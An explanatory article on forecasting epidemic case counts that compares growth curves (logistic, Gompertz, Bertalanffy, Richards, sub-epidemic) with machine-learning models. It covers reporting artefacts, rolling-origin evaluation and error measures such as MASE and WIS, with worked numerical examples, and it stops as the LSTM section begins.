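# Growth curves and machine-learning models for forecasting epidemic case counts

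## The forecasting task and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting an epidemic's case counts means predicting how many new cases of a disease health authorities will report over the coming days or weeks. Public health agencies use these forecasts to time interventions and allocate resources. The best-known models, called compartmental models, divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and describe how people move between the groups. They need data that are often missing. Spain, for example, stopped publishing the number of recovered COVID-19 patients in May 2020. Growth curves and machine-learning models can work from the case counts alone.

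A growth curve is a formula with a few parameters that describes the cumulative case count rising in an S shape to a ceiling. The forecaster adjusts the parameters until the curve fits the recent counts closely, then extends the curve to forecast future counts. A machine-learning model has many parameters and learns its pattern from past data. Examples include large collections of decision trees and neural networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries information forward along a sequence.

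*Forecasting COVID-19 spreading through an ensemble of classical and machine learning models* (Heredia Cacha, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues, 2023) applied growth curves and machine-learning models to Spanish data from 2021. Most of the growth curves had three adjustable parameters, fitted to the last 30 days of cumulative counts. The machine-learning models trained on eight months of daily counts and took the previous 14 days as input, and some versions also received vaccination, mobility and weather data. A growth curve can only rise, slow down and level off, whereas a machine-learning model can take almost any shape its training data support, including the shape of the noise. When does this extra flexibility reduce out-of-sample error, meaning error on later counts not used in fitting?

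### What a case count records

A reported case is a person whose positive test reached a health authority, so case counts miss every infected person who never took a test. Heredia Cacha and colleagues note that in Spain, tests were scarce at the start of the pandemic, testing concentrated on people with symptoms, and holidays could change testing patterns. If testing doubles while infections stay level, the count may well rise, and a model that uses only counts cannot distinguish this from a rise in infections.

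Case counts also vary with the day of the week. A spectral analysis of daily US cases in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* found a 7.0-day cycle, which suggests it comes more from office and laboratory schedules than from the virus. Counts may be lowest on days other than Saturday and Sunday because reports lag behind tests. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, examined 13 states that reported mostly daily from March 2020 to February 2022. Across all 13, counts were lowest on Sundays and Mondays and highest on Thursdays and Fridays, but in Colorado and North Dakota they dipped on the weekend, and the pattern changed between phases of the pandemic. For Europe in 2020, *Country-report pattern corrections of new cases* reports a shortfall of roughly 20% on both Mondays and Tuesdays.

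A forecaster who compares Monday's count with Friday's will therefore see a decline that never happened. The usual remedies are weekly totals and seven-day averages. A seven-day average centred on a given day includes the three days after it. This is fine for describing the past, but the average centred on the day of the forecast cannot be calculated that day.

Case counts also change after publication. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, distinguish the reference date, which a count describes, from the report date, when a given version of that count became available. Late reports usually raise a count, a process epidemiologists call backfill. For COVID-19 insurance claims with a reference date of 1 August 2021, the figures for most US states took more than 180 days to settle. Agencies' first estimates of influenza-like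 illness can change by up to 25% in either direction, and revisions can continue for 40 weeks, according to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*.

Backfill is especially harmful at the most recent end of the series, where a forecast starts. When a health authority files tests under the day of collection, the last few days are always incomplete, so the epidemic seems to be declining even while it grows. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*. They also warn that testing a method years later on the finished data gives it information that nobody had at the time, so the result shows its best-case performance. Some researchers do this knowingly, as a simplification. The alternative is to test on an archive that keeps every version of every count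 with its date of issue. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes such an archive for the United States.

### New cases and running totals

Incident counts are the new cases in each day or week, and cumulative counts are their running total. For the same outbreak, the cumulative curve looks much smoother than the incident curve, mostly because of the summing. Suppose an outbreak produces 1,000 cases a day and reporting noise shifts each day's count by about 200 in either direction, independently of the other days. The noise in the daily counts is then about 20%. After 100 days the total is near 100,000, but the noise in it is only about 2,000, or 2%, because it grows with the square root of the number of days. Each day's total also contains all the errors in the previous day's total, so neighbouring points are wrong in the same direction by nearly the same amount and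 form a smooth curve.

Least-squares fitting, the common way to fit a curve, treats the error at each point as independent of the others. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) measured what happens when the errors are not independent. They simulated 39-week outbreaks, 500 at each of three noise levels, and fitted a transmission model to the new cases and then to the running totals. From each fit they took a 99% confidence interval for the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Intervals from the running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. The estimates were about right on average, but the intervals were much too narrow.

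Studies of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2015 are consistent with this result. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found that the median interval was about 85% narrower for models that used cumulative counts than for models that used weekly or similar counts, though the comparison rests on only 16 estimates. King and colleagues advise modellers never to fit models to cumulative data. They used a transmission model rather than a growth curve, but their warning also applies to fitting a growth curve to running totals by least squares, which makes the same assumption about errors. Forecasters can still use growth curves by taking the day-to-day differences of the formula for total cases and fitting the resulting formula to new cases.

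### Testing a forecast on later data

The forecast origin is the date a forecast is made, and the model may not use data from after that date. The horizon is how far past the origin the forecast reaches. Horizons of 7, 14 and 30 days are typical for daily counts, and *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all three. A turning point is when new cases switch from rising to falling, or the reverse.

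In-sample error measures how far a model is from the data it was fitted to. It is a poor guide to forecast accuracy, because a model with enough parameters can pass through every past point, including the noise. Out-of-sample error measures how far the model's forecasts are from later data.

Even an out-of-sample error means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest is the persistence baseline, which forecasts that the next counts will equal the last one observed. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that if a series is a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step, persistence is the best forecast possible, and any method that seems to beat it has been lucky. Because daily counts vary by day of the week, a forecaster can instead repeat the count from the same weekday of the previous week,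 or use weekly totals as *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* does. Persistence never forecasts a turning point because it assumes that counts will not change.

Testing a model from a single forecast origin shows only how it performs in the phase of the wave where that origin falls. A rolling-origin test repeats the forecast from many successive origins. An invented outbreak with weekly new cases of 160, 240, 360, 480, 600, 540 and 432 can illustrate this, using a simple growth rule that multiplies the latest count by its ratio to the previous count.

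The test begins at the end of week 3, when only the counts 160, 240 and 360 are available. The last ratio was 1.5, so the rule forecasts 540 for week 4, while persistence forecasts 360. The actual count turns out to be 480, so the error is 60 for the rule and 120 for persistence. The analyst then moves the origin to the end of week 4, adds 480 to the usable data, recalculates the ratio and repeats the procedure.

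| Forecast origin | New cases one week later | Growth rule (error) | Persistence (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 3 | 480 | 540 (60) | 360 (120) |
| End of week 4 | 600 | 640 (40) | 480 (120) |
| End of week 5 | 540 | 750 (210) | 600 (60) |
| End of week 6 | 432 | 486 (54) | 540 (108) |

The growth rule gives the more accurate forecast three times out of four, but it does much worse at the turning point. It would have looked very poor if the evaluation had used a fixed origin at week 5, and excellent if the origin had been week 4.

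With real models, the forecaster must choose at every origin whether to refit the model or only feed it the new data. Forecasters commonly refit simple statistical models each time, but Hewamalage and colleagues observe that the more usual practice for learned models is to feed in the new data and retrain only occasionally. Real models also create more ways for future data to leak into training by accident. This happens when the analyst smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it, or trains on many regions at once when one region's record runs past another's forecast origin. Plots can also mislead, because a chart of one-step persistence forecasts looks like a superb fit even though it is only the true series shifted by one step.

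### Error measures

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss, in cases. With y for the true count, ŷ for the forecast and n for the number of forecasts:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |y − ŷ|

The growth rule has a mean absolute error (MAE) of (60 + 40 + 210 + 54)/4 = 91 cases, and persistence has an MAE of 102. An MAE of 91 would be very good for a large country but very poor for a village, so MAEs need some scaling to be compared across places.

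The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the true count:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |y − ŷ| / y

The growth rule's four errors are 12.5%, 6.7%, 38.9% and 12.5%, which average 17.6%, compared with 20.3% for persistence. MAPE is undefined when the true count is zero and can become very large when the count is small. It also favours models that forecast low, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount.

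The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the MAE by the average step-to-step change in the training data, which is the error that persistence would have made there:

MASE = MAE / [ (1/(T − 1)) Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| ], with the sum over training steps t = 2 to T

With weeks 1 to 3 as training data, the changes are 80 and 120, their average is 100, and the growth rule has a MASE of 0.91. A score below 1 means the forecast's average error is smaller than that of one-step persistence on the training data. This is a hard standard for a forecast four weeks ahead, so a score above 1 at a long horizon does not necessarily mean the forecast is poor. Series that change little from week to week in the training data are a bigger problem, because a denominator close to zero makes the score very large. Panja and colleagues left MASE out for some COVID-19 series with many zeros, and in their results for dengue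 in Taiwan one neural network scores above 4,000 while the best model scores 0.15.

R² compares the squared errors with those of a forecaster who always names the average of the test data, ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and there is no lower limit. The four true counts in the table average 513, and their squared distances from that average add up to 15,948. The growth rule's squared errors add up to 52,216, so its R² is 1 − 3.27 = −2.27. Persistence gets −1.76. The ranking is reversed because squaring makes the growth rule's one miss of 210 outweigh all the other errors. Both scores are also poor, partly because R² compares the forecasts with the average of the test weeks, which nobody could have known in advance.

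All these measures score a single number. Many epidemic forecasts come as ranges, and the first thing to check about a range is its coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside:

coverage = (number of outcomes inside the range) / n

Suppose the growth rule's 80% range extends 20% either side of each forecast. The ranges are 432 to 648, 512 to 768, 600 to 900 and 389 to 583. Three of the four outcomes fall inside their ranges, so coverage is 75%, close to the target of 80%. Coverage alone is a poor score, because a forecaster can raise it just by widening the ranges.

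The weighted interval score (WIS) closes that loophole by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for COVID-19 forecasts. For one range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range, or 0)

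The WIS then combines K such ranges with the forecast's median m:

WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ ] / (K + ½)

In the growth rule's worst week, the median was 750, the 80% range was 600 to 900, and the outcome was 540. With α = 0.2, the interval score is 300 + 10 × 60 = 900, and the WIS is (105 + 90)/1.5 = 130. Persistence with the same relative width has a median of 600 and a range of 480 to 720, which contains the outcome, so its WIS is only (30 + 24)/1.5 = 36. Lower scores are better. The relative WIS is a forecast's WIS divided by the baseline's, here about 3.6, and a value below 1 means the forecast scored better than the baseline. Forecast hubs, projects that collect many teams' forecasts before the outcome is known, use K = 11 ranges plus the median.

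The WIS is measured in cases, and for a forecast without a range it equals the absolute error. It is proper, meaning that forecasters gain nothing by reporting something other than what they believe. It also gives credit for being close to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, centred on about 60 and 80 cases, when the outcome is 190. The forecast centred on 80 has the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, ranks the other forecast first. For planning hospital beds, the WIS seems more sensible.

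### Small errors on large totals

In these formulas, y can be either new cases or the running total, and the same forecast can have very different percentage errors on the two. Suppose that a region has had 1,000,000 cases, 7,000 of them reported in the past week. A growth curve that is levelling off forecasts a total of 1,002,000 next week, which implies 2,000 new cases. A new wave then begins, 14,000 people test positive, and the total reaches 1,014,000. The forecast of the total is off by 12,000 in 1,014,000, or 1.2%. The implied forecast of new cases is off by 12,000 in 14,000, or 86%, and it has weekly cases falling when they actually rose. A persistence forecast, which repeats the past week's 7,000 new cases, would have been off by 50%. A forecast of no new cases would have been off by only 1.4% on the total.

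R² is no more trustworthy here. If the analyst adds each of the growth rule's four forecasts to the total known at its origin, the errors are still 60, 40, 210 and 54 cases. But the totals climb from 1,240 to 2,812 over the test weeks, so the benchmark's squared errors become much larger, and R² rises from −2.27 to 0.96. The MAPE drops from 17.6% to 4.4%, although none of the forecasts has improved. A growth curve with an R² of 0.96 on running totals may therefore forecast worse than a learned model with an R² of 0.5 on daily counts. The comparison is fair only if both models' errors are measured on new cases, from the same origins and at the same horizon.

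## Logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy curves

Most epidemic growth curves are solutions of a differential equation in which the rate of new cases depends on the cumulative number of cases so far. Logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy curves all level off at a final size, and each has three parameters in its basic form. They differ in the fraction of the final size reached when new cases peak, and this difference alone can change a forecast of the final size by more than half.

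### From populations and mortality to epidemics

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the logistic curve in 1838 to predict population growth, according to *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of COVID-19 outbreak severity* (2020). Benjamin Gompertz published his curve in 1825 as a law of how the death rate rises with age, and insurers soon used it to project the risk of death. From the 1920s, forecasters applied it to tobacco sales, railway traffic and the demand for cars, and biologists to the growth of cattle and clams, according to *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017).

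The Bertalanffy curve began as a model of body growth. August Pütter proposed in 1920 that an animal grows as long as it builds tissue faster than it breaks it down, and Ludwig von Bertalanffy later popularised the equation.

Cumulative cases in an outbreak also tend to rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring* (2022) lists earlier epidemic uses of growth curves, including a relative of the logistic for the 2003 SARS outbreaks, the logistic for Ebola in West Africa and the Gompertz for Zika in Brazil. In early 2020, *Prediction and analysis of Coronavirus Disease 2019* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2020) fitted all three curves to SARS and then to COVID-19 in China. Growth curves are still used in ensembles, as in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026).

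### The three equations

In the formulas below, C is the cumulative count at time t and K is the final size. The logistic equation and its solution are

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Early in an outbreak, C is much smaller than K, so the bracket in the equation is close to 1 and cases grow exponentially at rate r. With r = 0.2 per day, the count doubles about every 3.5 days. The relative growth rate then falls linearly as cases accumulate, reaching 0.1 per day at half the final size and zero at K. The parameter τ is the day of the inflection point. Changing it shifts the curve along the time axis without changing its shape.

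In the Gompertz equation, the growth rate falls with the logarithm of the count:

dC/dt = bC ln(K/C)

C(t) = K e^(−e^(−b(t − τ)))

Equivalently, cases on a Gompertz curve grow at a rate that decays exponentially, and b is the speed of that decay. *Empirical model for short-time prediction of COVID-19 spreading* (Català, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) presents the curve this way. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases and is growing at 0.4 per day, with b = 0.08. Ten days later, growth has slowed to 0.4 × e^(−0.8), or 0.18 per day. New cases peak when the growth rate has fallen to b, here after 20 days, and the final size is 100 × e^(0.4/0.08), about 14,800. With b = 0.07 it would be about 30,300, so a small error in b can double the forecast, and early data do not determine the final size.

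The Bertalanffy equation has one term for growth and another for loss:

dC/dt = pC^(2/3) − qC

C(t) = K(1 − e^(−q(t − t₀)/3))³, where K = (p/q)³

In an animal, C is body mass. Tissue builds up at the rate pC^(2/3), which depends on surface area, and breaks down at the rate qC, which depends on mass. Growth stops at K, where the two rates are equal. The constant q/3 sets how fast the curve approaches K, and t₀ is the time at which the curve starts from zero. Substituting u = C^(1/3) gives du/dt = (p − qu)/3, so u approaches p/q exponentially. Some authors use the exponent 3/4 instead of 2/3. The solution then contains a fourth power, the rate is q/4 and K is (p/q)⁴.

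### Where new cases peak

New cases peak at the inflection point, where dC/dt is greatest. Each equation gives dC/dt in terms of C, so a forecaster can find the peak by differentiating dC/dt with respect to C and setting the result to zero.

The rate of new cases, dC/dt, peaks where its derivative with respect to C is zero. For the logistic curve, dC/dt = rC − rC²/K, and the derivative, r − 2rC/K, is zero at C = K/2, half the final size. For the Gompertz curve, dC/dt = bC ln(K/C), and the derivative, b ln(K/C) − b, is zero when ln(K/C) = 1, so the peak comes at C = K/e, about 37% of the final size.

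For the Bertalanffy equation, write the exponent as a. The derivative is zero when apC^(a−1) = q. At the ceiling, growth and loss balance, so pK^(a−1) = q as well. Combining the two gives

C/K = a^(1/(1−a))

The Bertalanffy curve grows fastest at a fraction a^(1/(1−a)) of its final size. With a = 2/3 this is (2/3)³ = 8/27, about 30%, and with a = 3/4 it is (3/4)⁴ = 81/256, about 32%. *A general Richards family growth curve fit in European livestock*, which models the body weight of farm animals, uses the same expression for a whole family of curves. Setting a = 2 gives the logistic's 1/2, and as a approaches 1 the value approaches the Gompertz's 1/e.

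Suppose that new cases peak at 5,000 a day when the running total is 100,000. Each curve in the table is growing at that rate when it reaches that total.

| Curve | Share of final size at the peak | Implied final size | New cases a day, 30 days after the peak | Days from the peak to 90% of final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/2 (50%) | 200,000 | 900 | 22 |
| Gompertz | 1/e (37%) | 272,000 | 2,400 | 45 |
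| Bertalanffy, exponent 3/4 | 81/256 (32%) | 316,000 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Bertalanffy, exponent 2/3 | 8/27 (30%) | 338,000 | 3,200 | 68 |

The logistic wave is symmetric about its peak, so as many cases occur after the peak as before it. The Gompertz and both Bertalanffy curves have a fast rise and a long tail. A month after the peak, a hospital that planned its beds around the logistic would expect 900 new cases a day, but under the Gompertz it would face nearly three times as many. At the peak, all four curves give the same total and the same daily count, so only the earlier part of the wave can help to tell them apart.

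Gompertz and logistic curves can give very different final sizes when fitted to the same data. *Discrete Gompertz and Generalized Logistic models for early monitoring* fitted both types to the same 35 days of smoothed data from Cuba's first COVID-19 wave. The final size was 2,447 cases for the Gompertz curve and 1,826 for a variant of the logistic. When the record ended on 10 May 2020, the count was 1,781, which is 73% of the Gompertz final size and 98% of the logistic variant's.

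### Richards' curve

A forecaster who does not want to decide in advance where the peak falls can add a parameter for it. In 1959 F. J. Richards combined several existing growth functions in one equation:

dC/dt = rC[1 − (C/K)^s]

C(t) = K[1 + s e^(−rs(t − τ))]^(−1/s)

The new parameter s sets the shape of the curve, and new cases peak when the cumulative count reaches (1 + s)^(−1/s) of the final size. With s = 1 the equation is the logistic. As s approaches zero, the term 1 − (C/K)^s approaches s ln(K/C), so if the product rs stays fixed at b, the equation approaches the Gompertz. *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (2020) describes both cases.

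Epidemic modellers usually require s to be positive, which means new cases peak after the cumulative count has passed 37% of its final size. The Bertalanffy curve with exponent 2/3 corresponds to s = −1/3 with a negative r, so the usual Richards fit excludes it. A forecaster who wants a tail that long needs to allow for this curve separately.

The generalized logistic curve, which the Cuban study used, changes the early growth instead:

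dC/dt = rC^m(1 − C/K)

When m = 1, this is the ordinary logistic curve. When m is between 0 and 1, early growth is slower than exponential, and new cases peak when the cumulative count reaches m/(1 + m) of its final size. The Cuban fit had m = 0.76, which puts the peak at 43% of the final size.

Brunner and Kühleitner (2020), in *Forecasting the final disease size*, use a more general equation, dC/dt = pC^a − qC^b, that includes most of these curves. Setting (a, b) to (1, 2) gives the logistic curve, and (2/3, 1) and (3/4, 1) give the two Bertalanffy curves in the table. The Gompertz curve is the limit as b decreases to 1 with a fixed at 1.

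### One name, several formulas

Different papers use the name Bertalanffy for different formulas. In fisheries it usually means a curve for the length of a fish, K(1 − e^(−k(t − t₀))). This is the mass formula without the cube, because length is roughly proportional to the cube root of mass. The length curve has no inflection point, so if it were fitted to an epidemic, new cases would be highest on the first day and fall from then on.

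Jia and colleagues use K(1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))^c and let the data determine the exponent c. New cases then peak when the total reaches (1 − 1/c)^c of the final size, which is 8/27 for c = 3 and approaches 1/e as c grows. Their fit for Wuhan had an exponent of about 15 (the published table apparently swaps the rate and the exponent). With that exponent, new cases peak at 36% of the final size, so the fitted Bertalanffy curve was almost a Gompertz curve. The two also gave similar forecasts for Wuhan, 57,447 cases from the Bertalanffy and 56,258 from the Gompertz, while the logistic gave 49,852.

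Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, notes that the name "Bertalanffy" is also used for one common form of the Richards equation. A result for "the Bertalanffy model" is therefore hard to interpret without checking the formula.

Rate constants are not directly comparable between curves either. In the table above, the logistic has r = 0.1 and the Gompertz has b = 0.05, although in both outbreaks cumulative cases are growing at 5% a day when daily cases peak.

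### Fitting by least squares

Fitting a curve by least squares means finding the parameters that make the sum of squared errors (SSE) as small as possible:

SSE = Σ (f(tⱼ) − yⱼ)²

Here yⱼ is the observed count at time tⱼ and f(tⱼ) is the value on the curve. The computer starts from a guess at the parameters, calculates the curve and its SSE, and adjusts the parameters to lower the SSE until no small change lowers it further. The search can stop at a combination of parameters that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. To deal with this, *GrowthPredict* (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024), a software toolbox for growth curves, repeats the search from many random starting points.

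Finding the best fit becomes much harder when the shape of the curve must also be estimated. Brunner and Kühleitner fitted their five-parameter equation to monthly Ebola totals, which took a computer about a week per dataset. Some parameters needed 30 or more decimal places because changing them slightly ruined the fit.

Least squares gives every point equal weight. Counts near the peak usually differ from the curve by more cases than early counts do, so the noisiest days influence the fit most. GrowthPredict also offers maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed counts most probable, allowing for noise that grows with the count.

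The toolbox uses a parametric bootstrap to put a range around the forecast. It adds random noise to the best-fitting curve to produce, say, 300 artificial outbreaks, refits the curve to each one and extends all the fits into the future. The middle 95% of the results form the range. Since every artificial outbreak comes from the same curve, the range leaves out the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape. This is a serious omission when the choice of shape moves the final size from 200,000 to 338,000, as in the table above.

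### New cases or running totals

The observed count y can be either new cases or the running total. GrowthPredict fits dC/dt to new cases. Jia and colleagues, Català and colleagues, and Molina-Cuevas fitted C to the running total.

The false certainty that King and colleagues found in cumulative fits arises partly because successive totals share errors and summing hides noise. Fitting new cases instead removes both problems, but the forecasts would still be too certain because the models left out chance events in transmission. Without these, the range around a forecast widened far too slowly with the horizon. Ordinary growth curves have the same problem because they also follow a fixed path once the parameters are set.

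A reporting change in China illustrates the problem of shared errors. On 12 February 2020, the confirmed count jumped by 13,332 in a day. The jump affects one point in the series of new cases, but it makes every later point in the running total too high by 13,332, which distorts the fitted curve. Jia and colleagues subtracted the jump before fitting and added it back to the final size. Català and colleagues fitted separate Gompertz curves to the data from Hubei province before and after the change.

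Cumulative counts also make poor curves look good. For mainland China, the Gompertz and logistic curves of Jia and colleagues both had an R² of 0.99 on cumulative cases, but on new cases the Gompertz curve had an R² of 0.34 and the logistic curve 0.92.

Brunner and Kühleitner also fitted cumulative counts, but they divided each squared error by the number of new cases at that time because they argued that cumulative counts are most uncertain around the peak. With ordinary least squares, every forecast of the final size of the West African Ebola epidemic made from month 16 onwards was too low, whereas the weighted fits gave some forecasts that were too high and others that were too low. The weighting seems to be an improvement, but errors in neighbouring totals are still correlated, so the uncertainty ranges from such a fit would probably remain too narrow.

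### Choosing a curve with AICc

A curve with more parameters always fits the past at least as well as a simpler curve that it contains. The corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) charges for the extra parameters. For n data points, k parameters and normally distributed errors,

AICc = n ln(SSE) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

A lower corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc) is better. Its first term falls as the fit improves, the second adds 2 for every parameter, and the third adds a further penalty that matters when data are few. With 30 days of counts, the second and third terms total 6.9 for a logistic curve with three parameters and 9.6 for a Richards curve with four. The Richards curve therefore needs a sum of squared errors (SSE) about 8.5% lower than the logistic curve's to have the lower AICc.

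Each curve gets a weight proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is its AICc minus the lowest AICc in the set, and the weights add up to 1. The weight is often interpreted as the probability that the curve is the best in the set.

Molina-Cuevas applied this method to cumulative cases up to 28 April 2020. For the European Union, the Richards curve had a weight of 0.94 and an inflection point at 39% of the final size. For the United States, a three-parameter Gompertz curve ranked first with a weight of only 0.48, and the fitted Richards curve was practically a Gompertz curve, with s = 0.005. The logistic curve ranked last in every region, although its adjusted R² was at least 0.997 in each.

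The odds against the logistic in the European data were about 10³¹ to 1, but the calculation exaggerates the differences between curves. AICc in this form assumes independent errors, and the errors in running totals are correlated. The ranking may still be right. The logistic in that comparison also had an extra parameter for the starting level, and the best fit started the European epidemic at about minus 10,500 cases. Molina-Cuevas recommends checking whether the parameters make epidemiological sense as well as comparing AICc, which would catch this impossible value.

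The best curve also varies between places. *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets* compared four curves on Ebola data and found that the Richards curve was best for Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Gompertz curve would have put the turning point there too early. Brunner and Kühleitner found 245 pairs of exponents whose SSE on the complete Ebola record was within 17% of the lowest, so even a finished epidemic may not determine the shape very precisely. AICc is also an in-sample measure, so the curve with the lowest value is the candidate that best describes past data, and all the candidates may forecast poorly.

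### What the curves assume about transmission

Growth curves do not model transmission between people, but some can be derived from models that do. *Estimating the daily trend in the size of the COVID-19 infected population* applies the logistic curve to Wuhan and interprets K as the number of people susceptible to the disease. Under this interpretation, growth is proportional to the number of infected people times the number not yet infected, and the epidemic slows because fewer people remain to be infected. Taken literally, this means that everyone who has been infected stays infectious permanently.

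*From networked SIS model to the Gompertz function* (2021) points out that the logistic curve also follows from a model in which people recover and can catch the disease again. In that model, the curve describes the number of people infected at a given moment. Because such different assumptions produce the same curve, a good fit is weak evidence for any of them.

In many outbreaks, K is better understood as the total that the outbreak will reach if the current slowdown continues than as the number of susceptible people. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* fitted logistic curves to Ebola cases in Liberia in 2014, and the expected final size was 0.1% to 0.12% of the population. Cases slowed because people changed their behaviour and health workers intervened, while most of the population was still susceptible.

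The Gompertz curve matches this situation more directly. *Time-dependent SI model for epidemiology and applications to Covid-19* (2020) derives it from a model in which the population is so large that susceptible people never run short, and the transmission rate decays exponentially. Català and colleagues argue for the curve on the grounds that in early 2020 no country was close to herd immunity and control measures were driving the decline in transmission. They estimated that the growth rate was decaying at about 0.2 per day in Chinese regions, where restrictions were very strict, and treated this as an upper limit for other countries. The argument is plausible for a lockdown that stays in place, but there is less reason to expect exponential decay when governments add and remove measures one at a time.

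Richards' curve is linked to the standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. In both, the growth rate of cumulative cases falls steadily as cases accumulate, and *A parsimonious description and cross-country analysis of COVID-19 epidemic curve* (2020) approximates the falling rate in the standard model with the Richards equation. *Large-scale Epidemiological modeling* (2024) uses the link to estimate the reproduction number from the parameters of Richards curves fitted to weekly cases of mosquito-borne diseases in Brazil.

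The Bertalanffy curve has the weakest connection to transmission. Its loss term represents the breakdown of tissue, which has no obvious counterpart in an epidemic because cases never leave the running total. The growth term is easier to defend. When C is small, the equation with exponent 2/3 makes cumulative cases grow with the cube of time, which is slower than exponential. Chowell and colleagues note that slower-than-exponential growth is plausible for diseases such as Ebola that spread through close contact. When they fitted the generalized logistic to the 2022 US mpox epidemic, they estimated m between 0.8 and 0.9, which means growth was slightly slower than exponential.

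### One curve, one wave

All of these curves have a single inflection point, so new cases rise once and fall once. As C approaches K, dC/dt approaches zero, and the equation cannot produce a second rise. If school reopenings or a new variant push cumulative cases past K, the forecaster has to fit a new curve to the new wave and decide which day it began, which is much clearer in hindsight.

Sub-epidemic models handle several waves by adding curves together. Chowell, Tariq and Hyman (2019), in *A novel sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic waves*, treat an epidemic as a series of overlapping outbreaks in different groups, for example in different hospitals. Each outbreak i follows a generalized logistic curve:

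dCᵢ/dt = r Aᵢ₋₁ Cᵢ^m (1 − Cᵢ/Kᵢ)

The switch Aᵢ₋₁ is 0 until the previous outbreak passes a threshold number of cases, and 1 afterwards. The first outbreak starts with its switch on. Each outbreak is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, so Kᵢ = K₁e^(−d(i−1)), where d is the rate of decline. The epidemic total is the sum of all the Cᵢ. The model has five parameters (the threshold, d, r, m and K₁), however many outbreaks it contains.

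With a first outbreak of 2,000 cases, a threshold of 800 and d = 0.3, the successive outbreak sizes are 2,000, 1,482, 1,098, 813 and 602. The fifth outbreak never reaches 800 cases, so it cannot trigger a sixth, and the epidemic ends at about 5,995 cases in total. A higher threshold delays each outbreak until the previous one is further along, which produces separate waves, while a low threshold makes the outbreaks merge into one long plateau.

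The 2003 SARS epidemic in Singapore spread through three major hospitals and had two overlapping waves, which peaked in mid-March and early April. A single logistic or Richards curve could fit only one peak. The sub-epidemic model reproduced both, and its mean absolute error on the fitted data was 1.7 cases a day, against 2.0 for the logistic and 2.1 for the Richards curve. In forecasts ten days ahead, its average error was 4.9 cases, against 4.8 for each of the others, but its 95% ranges contained 74% of outcomes, compared with 68% for the logistic and 59% for the Richards curve.

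The model forecast the second wave in Singapore only once the data included its start. In the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it outperformed the single curves but missed a large increase in early 2019. Because the model assumes a regular pattern of thresholds and shrinking sizes, it can forecast a series of similar outbreaks but not an outbreak that breaks the pattern. Different combinations of outbreaks can also produce nearly the same total curve over the observed period but different forecasts.

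Later versions combine several such models in an ensemble. *An ensemble n-sub-epidemic modeling framework for short-term forecasting epidemic trajectories* applies this approach to COVID-19 in the United States. Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues (2024) test it against standard statistical methods on the 2022–2023 mpox epidemic in *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks*.

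## LSTMs and other learned models

LSTMs, random forests and gradient boosting learn from examples that pair past case counts with the counts that followed. They have far more adjustable parameters than a growth curve, so using them involves much work to limit their flexibility and find more data.

### Cutting a series into examples

The forecaster first cuts the series into overlapping windows. If the input is 14 days of new cases and the output is the next day's count, a year of daily data gives 351 training examples.

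| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days 1 to 14 | Day 15 |
| 2 | Days 2 to 15 | Day 16 |
| 351 | Days 351 to 364 | Day 365 |

Neighbouring examples share 13 of their 14 input days, so the 351 examples contain much less information than 351 independent observations. A year contains only 24 such non-overlapping windows and perhaps two or three waves.

A longer window gives the model more history but leaves fewer examples. A 14-day window contains each day of the week twice, which lets the model learn the weekly reporting cycle. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) compared LSTMs and related networks on six collections of series, using windows slightly longer than one seasonal cycle (9 days for a weekly cycle) and windows slightly longer than the forecast horizon. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Method for the Fitting and Prediction*,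 gave an LSTM up to 21 days of COVID-19 data because the incubation period can last 14 days.

### One step of an LSTM

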